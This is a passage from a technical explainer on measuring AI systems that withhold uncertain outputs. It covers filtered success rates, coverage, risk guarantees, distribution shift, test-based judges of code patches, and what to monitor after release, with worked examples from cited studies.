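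In the 1,000-task example, releasing everything has a utility of 0.6 − τ, and applying the policy has a utility of 0.5 × (0.8 − τ). The two are equal at τ = 0.4, so the filter helps anyone with a higher τ and harms anyone with a lower one. This threshold equals the success rate of the withheld outputs, 40%, because withholding a group of outputs helps exactly when their success rate is below τ. The withheld outputs' success rate can't be calculated from the filtered success rate alone.

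### A selector that helped on one test and lost to silence on another

Terven and colleagues used this utility to compare ways of teaching Qwen3-14B, an open language model, when to answer. In one set of experiments, they kept the model's answers the same and changed only the filter. The simpler filter used self-verification scores, which they calibrated on 500 questions with known answers. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights that they trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right. Each filter released an answer if the estimated probability that it was correct was above τ.

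The main tests used two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, on 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On average across the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Terven and colleagues then applied the same filters, unchanged, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a dataset of questions people typed into Google.

| Test and threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: risk | Filter: utility | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk | Selector: utility |
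|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 | about 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | +0.000 | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| TriviaQA, both | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |
| NQ-Open, both | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

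On TriviaQA, the selector had higher utility than the simpler filter at both thresholds, but for different reasons. At 0.65, it made fewer errors with almost the same coverage. At 0.85, the simpler filter released only two answers, both right, while the selector answered far more questions at a higher risk that was still within the 15% limit. The headline result, more answers with fewer errors, therefore doesn't describe either threshold very well. The average utility gain was 0.018, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.026.

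The selector's gain came from learning to put the answers in a better order, not from the extra training data alone. Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 graded answers to fit a control that could only rescale the original confidence score, which can't change the order. The control's utility was the same as the simpler filter's.

On NQ-Open, the selector still raised the filtered success rate from 36% to 57%. But 57% is below both thresholds, so the selector's utility was negative, and a system that always abstained would have scored higher. A report that gave only filtered success rates would make this look like a clear improvement. At the 0.65 setting, 54% of the released answers were right, so someone with a τ of 0.5 would have gained a little from them, while someone who needed 65% would have lost.

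Strict grading accounts for part of that loss. The grading program accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers. In a review of 150 responses, a person working with ChatGPT's suggestions judged that 40 answers marked wrong were correct. With those corrections, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA was almost unchanged. Its utility on NQ-Open rose to about −0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the test doesn't establish whether the selector is better or worse than withholding every answer there.

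Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, using the utility as its reward. They ran each of four versions of the training three times. The best version had a utility of +0.009 on TriviaQA, lower than both filters, and the differences between versions varied too much from run to run to support a conclusion. One difficulty they identify is that the training compares each response with others to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, τ cancels out and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

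Telling the untrained model the threshold had little effect. On a smaller set of 200 TriviaQA questions, it answered 78% at a threshold of 0.60 and 75% at 0.95, while the selector's coverage fell from 46% to 1%. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, so evaluators need to measure how a given model responds to a stated penalty.

### The case for the filtered rate

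The filtered success rate is still the right number for someone deciding whether to trust a released output. A developer who opens a proposed patch wants to know how likely it is to be right, regardless of how many others were withheld, and only the filtered rate measures that. The yield could be 5% because the system releases many patches, most of them bad, or because it releases a few, most of them good, and the developer should treat the two cases very differently.

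Under the threshold rule, a user should act on a released output if its chance of being right is above the user's own τ. Without other information, the filtered rate is the best estimate of that chance, so the user doesn't need to know the coverage to decide.

The other argument concerns people's time. If experts check every released output, the filtered rate is the number of good outputs per check. Saving reviewers' time was part of Cambronero and colleagues' case for filtering at Google. When reviewers can handle only a fixed number of patches and bugs are plentiful, maximising the filtered rate also maximises the number of fixes. Google's strictest setting left 12 of 174 bugs, with a success rate of 53%. Filling 174 reviews at that setting would take about 2,500 similar bugs and produce about 92 fixes, compared with about 20 from 174 reviews without a filter.

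### What a fix has to be worth

The argument is weaker when the supply of bugs is limited. If Google had only the 174 bugs, the strictest setting would save reviewing time but lose some fixes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a fix is worth. Cambronero and colleagues leave the cost of reviews and the value of fixes to future work, but their published rates allow a rough calculation.

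Suppose a developer reviews one patch for each bug the system shows, every review takes the same time, and a correct fix is worth V reviews. The net value of a setting is then V times the expected number of correct fixes, minus the number of reviews.

| Setting | Reviews | Expected fixes | Net value if V = 3 | V = 8 | V = 12 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters, top tenth | 12 | 6.4 | **7** | 39 | 64 | 115 |
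| Both filters, top quarter | 25 | 8.8 | 1 | **45** | 80 | 150 |
| Both filters, positive verdict | 33 | 9.6 | −4 | 44 | **82** | 158 |
| No filter | 174 | 19.6 | −115 | −17 | 62 | **219** |

The best setting depends on V. If a fix is worth less than about 1.9 reviews, even the strictest setting wastes time, so the system should show nothing. The strictest setting is best from there up to about 5.4, the 25-bug setting up to about 9.8, and the 33-bug setting up to about 14. Above that, it is best for developers to look at every patch. The bug filter alone is never best, because it requires 38 reviews for about eight fixes, which is more work for fewer fixes than the 33-bug setting.

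The choice of setting should depend on how many fixes the extra reviews add, because maximizing the filtered success rate would mean using the strictest setting whatever a fix was worth, and maximizing the yield would mean using no filter. Going from 12 reviews to 25 adds 2.4 fixes, or about one for every 5.4 extra reviews, even though the 25-bug setting has an average success rate of 35%. The next eight reviews add 0.8 of a fix, and the last 141 add about ten.

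V could easily be well above 14. If a review takes 15 minutes and the patch saves a developer a day's work, V is about 32. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the developer might trust a bad patch and have to redo the work, or might stop reading the system's patches after too many poor ones. It also leaves out the computing time for 20 repair attempts on every bug, which the bug filter saves.

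The boundaries are also approximate. The 53% success rate comes from only 12 bugs. If the true rate were 40%, the strictest setting would stop being best at a V of about 3.3 instead of 5.4. The calculation also assumes that without a filter, every bug has a patch to review. Some attempts produced no patch, so there would be fewer than 174 reviews, which makes the case for showing everything somewhat stronger.

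### When the withheld output is a diagnosis

In medicine, a withheld output leaves a patient without a result. Programs that look for disease in photographs of the eye can't grade every image, because some are blurred or too dark. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program detects. If researchers leave out patients whose images couldn't be graded when they calculate it, sensitivity becomes a filtered success rate.

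The best-known example is IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its main trial, in which the system gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants with a full expert grading (96.1%). Among those 819, it detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%.

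Neither figure includes the other 33 people. How much this matters depends on how many of them had the disease and on whether a missing result counts as a missed case or a detected one.

| People with the disease among the 33 | Sensitivity if all of them count as missed | Sensitivity if all of them count as detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 8, the same share as in the other 819 | 84.0% | 87.9% |
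| All 33 | 74.9% | 89.2% |

If only eight of the 33 had the disease, the worst-case sensitivity would already fall below the trial's 85% target, even though the system produced a result for 96% of the people. The effect is large because those eight would be added to a group of only 198 people with the disease, not to all 852.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against discarding equivocal results, which are neither positive nor negative, when calculating a test's accuracy. Counting them once as positive and once as negative, as in the table, gives a range instead of a single inflated number.

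Which end of the range applies depends on what the clinic does with people who get no result. If it refers them all to an eye specialist, the eight who have the disease get the same referral as people the system flagged, and 87.9% is the fair figure. Specificity then falls from 89.5% to 86.1%, because 25 people without the disease are also referred. If the clinic instead sends everyone without a result home and nobody follows up, a withheld result is as bad for those eight as a wrong one, and the fair figure is 84.0%.

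## Will a filtered rate measured in testing hold in use?

A system's filtered success rate in use can differ from its rate in testing for four reasons. The filter may let through too few test outputs for a reliable estimate, the developer may have picked the filter threshold that looked best on the test data, the incoming tasks may change, and the judge of success may accept wrong outputs.

### Strict filters leave small samples

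Google's strictest filters reached a success rate of 53%, but on only 12 bugs. If each bug counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 77%.

| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 7% to 17% |
| Bug filter, top quarter of patches | 25 | 35% | 19% to 55% |
| Bug filter, top tenth of patches | 12 | 53% | 28% to 77% |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that filtering raised the rate, but the evidence that the strictest setting is better than the one before it is weak. The real intervals may be somewhat narrower, because a bug with several surviving patches can score a fraction, and fractions vary less than plain successes and failures.

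In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Ortiz did not interpret the selective risk, the error rate among released answers, at any threshold that released fewer than 50 answers. Even 50 can be too few when errors are rare. At one strict threshold, the model released 52 answers and got one wrong, a selective risk of 1.9% with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 10%.

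A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 10% needs at least 29 released outputs with no errors. The minimum rises to 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. At the 7% coverage of Google's strictest setting, getting 59 or 299 released outputs would require testing on about 860 or 4,300 bugs. Any error among the released outputs raises these numbers.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

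Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and a developer tries 20 filters that each release 12 outputs at random. The chance that at least one filter shows a success rate of 83% or more (at least 10 of its 12 outputs are right) is above 80%. Different thresholds on a single confidence score release overlapping sets of outputs, so luck has less effect, but the threshold that does best in testing will still tend to do worse on new tasks.

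Aiming for a fixed risk doesn't avoid the problem. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, point out that a threshold that just meets the target risk on held-out data can miss it on new data. The observed risk is about as likely to fall below the true risk as above it, so the true risk would exceed the target roughly half the time.

The usual remedy is to add a safety margin. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR:

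1. The operator sets a limit on selective risk and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee may fail.
2. A trained classifier produces outputs for *m* labelled examples that it has not seen before, and the algorithm sorts them by confidence.
3. The algorithm tries a threshold in the middle of the list and counts the errors among the outputs it would release.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the true risk. This is the error rate at which so few errors would appear with a probability of only δ/*k*, where *k* is the number of thresholds it will try.
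5. If the bound is below the limit, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halving the range each time takes *k* = log₂ *m* steps, rounded up.

Dividing δ by *k* accounts for the repeated attempts, because the *k* chances of failure then add up to δ at most.

In the 1,000-task example, the policy released 500 outputs and 100 of them were wrong, an observed risk of 20%. With 1,000 labelled tasks, SGR tries ten thresholds, so for a δ of 5% each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence. The upper bound on risk for 100 errors in 500 outputs is then about 25%. An operator who needs a guaranteed risk of at most 20% must release fewer outputs.

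Geifman and El-Yaniv used half of about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to set the threshold and the other half to check it, with a δ of 0.1%. Their classifier got about 6.5% of all images wrong. With the error limit on released outputs set at 1%, it released 78.6% of its outputs on the second half and got 0.92% of those wrong. The measured risk also stayed below the bound in all their other published tests.

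Jürgens and colleagues applied SGR to a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra by ranking candidate structures. The right structure was among the top 20 candidates for 47.6% of spectra. When up to 50% of released rankings were allowed to miss the right structure, the system could release up to 87% of its rankings, close to the 95% that perfect sorting would allow. The top candidate was right for only 13.1% of spectra, so even perfect sorting could release at most 26% under the same limit. SGR released only a small subset. Measured risk stayed within the limit throughout. But the 17,556 test spectra came from only 2,998 molecules, and errors on spectra of the same molecule are probably correlated. A bound that treats each spectrum as an independent trial may therefore be too optimistic for new molecules.

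*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, uses the same kind of bound for language models. It picks the loosest threshold for which the bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is within the limit. Because the search stops at the first failure, δ needn't be divided among the thresholds. But the search has to start from a threshold, fixed in advance, that releases more than a few answers, because with a δ of 5% even 28 answers without an error are not enough to establish a 10% limit. The 2025 preprint also describes taking the loosest threshold whose own bound is within the limit, which brings back some of the danger of trying many thresholds.

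In that preprint, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested COIN on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The error rate among released answers, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the limits they set. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, COIN released 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers at an error limit of 15%, compared with 49% for an earlier method.

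A single batch of answers can still exceed the limit. Wang, Duan and colleagues score each split by the share of correct answers released, or zero if the measured error rate is over the limit. At a limit of 25%, another model, Vicuna-13B, averaged 0.79 with COIN's standard bound and 0.92 with a looser bound. A looser bound can never release more answers, so the standard bound's lower average must come from splits that went over the limit. Each split scores at most 1, so the 0.13 gap implies that at least 13% of splits went over. This is compatible with a 95% guarantee, because the guarantee covers the long-run error rate, and the rate in any one batch varies around that by chance.

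### A guarantee over released outputs or over all tasks

SGR and COIN limit selective risk, the share of released outputs that are wrong. Other guarantees limit generalised risk, which is the number of wrong released outputs divided by the number of all tasks. Suppose a system releases 50 outputs for 1,000 tasks and 40 of those outputs are wrong. Its generalised risk is 4%, which is within a 5% limit, but its selective risk is 80%.

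Selective risk, the error rate among released outputs, is generalised risk divided by coverage, so a fixed limit on generalised risk allows a higher selective risk as coverage falls.

| Coverage | Highest selective risk under a 5% limit on generalised risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

The reverse problem can't occur. If at most 5% of released outputs are wrong, then at most 5% of all tasks end in a wrong released output.

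The weaker guarantee is easy to overlook in systems that use conformal prediction, which gives each task a set of possible answers built to contain the right one for, say, 90% of tasks. A release policy might then release an answer only when it is the only one in the set. A released answer is wrong only if the set missed the right one, so at most 10% of all tasks lead to a wrong release. The method doesn't limit the share of released answers that are wrong.

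### When the incoming tasks change

These guarantees assume that the tasks in use come from the same source as the labelled examples. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that no such guarantee is possible for changes the calibration data don't cover. The paper tested small language models that choose from a list of options, as a program might to route customer messages. The changes included new subject matter, shifts in how often each option was right, requests that no option fitted, and altered lists of options.

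Each release policy had a target risk of 10%. The number of tests in which it missed the target varied between models.

| Release policy | Tests over the target, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score with a certified threshold | 3 to 5 |
| Probability of the top option with a certified threshold | 5 to 15 |
| Conformal set with a single option | 9 to 14 |

The thresholds were certified at 90% confidence, which would allow about three failures in 27 even if the tasks hadn't changed. The learned score therefore came close to its guarantee, although nothing ensured that it would. Saeed and colleagues had trained it to predict errors on the original tasks and on two further datasets that represented changed conditions.

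A change in the tasks can also change coverage without changing selective risk. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the same 300 questions, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with only six, and kept the threshold at a stated confidence of 0.71.

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk without the threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk | 9.4% | 9.3% |
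| Correct answers released | 173 | 146 |

Someone who monitored only the filtered success rate would have noticed nothing, even though the system delivered 27 fewer correct answers.

When the model lost about two-thirds of its evidence, its overall error rate rose by less than four points and its average stated confidence fell by about three, which is close to what good calibration would require. Ortiz regards the result as a failure because median confidence stayed at 0.9 despite the lost evidence. That standard seems too strict, since many questions don't need 18 frames. The criticism better fits a second confidence score, the probability of the chosen answer. With a simpler prompt and only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

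Coverage and selective risk can also get worse together, as they did when Terven and colleagues moved their selector from trivia to search questions.

### Confident errors at strict targets

Some filters miss a strict target even when the tasks stay the same. Semantic entropy, which treats agreement among sampled answers as confidence, gives the best possible score to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Suppose 300 answers share the best score and 30 of them are wrong. No threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, so selective risk can't fall below 10%.

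Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this pattern in several small models. They set thresholds for Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, with target error rates of 15% and below. With entropy-based filters, the actual error rate stayed well above those targets. Adding a probe, like the one Zhang and colleagues used as a filter, brought the error rate much closer to the targets.

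Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Phillips and colleagues give a policy that releases nothing the same error rate as the unfiltered model. Their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered short questions, so the size of the problem in larger systems is unknown. An operator with a strict target can check for the problem by counting how many outputs tie for the best score and how many of those are wrong.

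### A judge that shares the filter's blind spots

A measured success rate depends on how outputs are judged correct, which for software is usually by running a set of tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently.

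A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches that differed and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, or about 31% if the undecided ones were wrong too.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked many more patches. They wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. For one issue, the original test tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they couldn't handle a password stored as a number.

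Stronger tests can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit published in November 2026, notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks that were too narrow because they depended on details of the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections, but some of the remaining tests may have the same fault, so some rejected patches may be correct.

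A faulty judge distorts the measured success rate most when the filter makes the same mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 300 are correct, 70 are near misses that pass the judge's tests, and 630 are wrong in ways the tests catch. Without a filter, the measured success rate is 37% and the true rate is 30%. Now compare two filters that each release 250 correct patches and 100 wrong ones.

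| | Filter that also accepts near misses | Filter with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches released | 250 | 250 |
| Near misses released | 65 | 10 |
| Other wrong patches released | 35 | 90 |
| Measured success rate | 90% | 74% |
| True success rate | 71% | 71% |

The filters are equally good, but the first appears far better because the errors it lets through are the ones the judge misses. In the extreme case, a developer who uses the same tests to filter and score patches will always measure 100%.

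Tests written by a language model are a likely source of such overlap, because the model can misread an issue the same way when writing both the patch and the test. The November audit describes an experiment in which patches first had to pass generated tests. Of those that passed, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed tests that the models hadn't seen. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed, but the share of these that failed the unseen tests rose from 22% to 25% for Claude and from 33% to 36% for GPT-4o. The experiment doesn't show how many of the failures came from a shared misreading.

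Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. For open-ended questions, COIN by default counts an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is above 0.7. The guarantee then limits how many released answers miss that threshold, but an answer that meets it can still contain a wrong date or name.

### What to monitor after release

Coverage is the easiest metric to monitor because it requires no grading. If a system normally releases half of its outputs and handles 1,000 tasks a day, chance alone will move daily coverage up or down by about three percentage points, so a larger change is worth investigating. Operators can also track what the system releases. Saeed and colleagues compared how often their models chose each option in each window of 50 tasks with how often they usually chose it. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each option was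 right, which monitors based on confidence or input content had missed.

Neither check measures whether the outputs are right, so someone also has to grade a random sample of released outputs. User complaints are no substitute, because users may not notice the most convincing errors. If the true success rate is 80%, a sample of about 250 outputs estimates it to within five percentage points.

Grading a random sample of withheld outputs shows how many correct ones the filter withholds. The November audit cites an experiment that used generated tests to filter patches. Of the accepted patches, 47.8% were correct, but the filter kept only 20% of all correct patches.

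The two samples together also help to explain a change:

| Coverage | Success rate of released outputs | Success rate of withheld outputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | More hard tasks are arriving, and the filter recognises them |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The outputs are getting worse, and the filter doesn't notice |
| Steady | Falls | Rises | The confidence score sorts outputs less well |
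| Steady | Rises | Rises | The system has improved, and a looser threshold may now be safe |

Without the withheld sample, the second and third rows look the same, but fixing the second requires a better model or fewer of the new tasks, while fixing the third requires a better confidence score.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about two or three false alarms a year if nothing has changed. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues switch to the stricter of two thresholds certified in advance, so a suspected change can only make the system more cautious. For a new guarantee, the operator needs newly labelled tasks, and should use some to choose the threshold and the rest to measure the success rate.

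The automatic judge also needs checking. People can re-examine a random sample of the released outputs it marked as correct, ideally without seeing the tests or the specification that the filter used.
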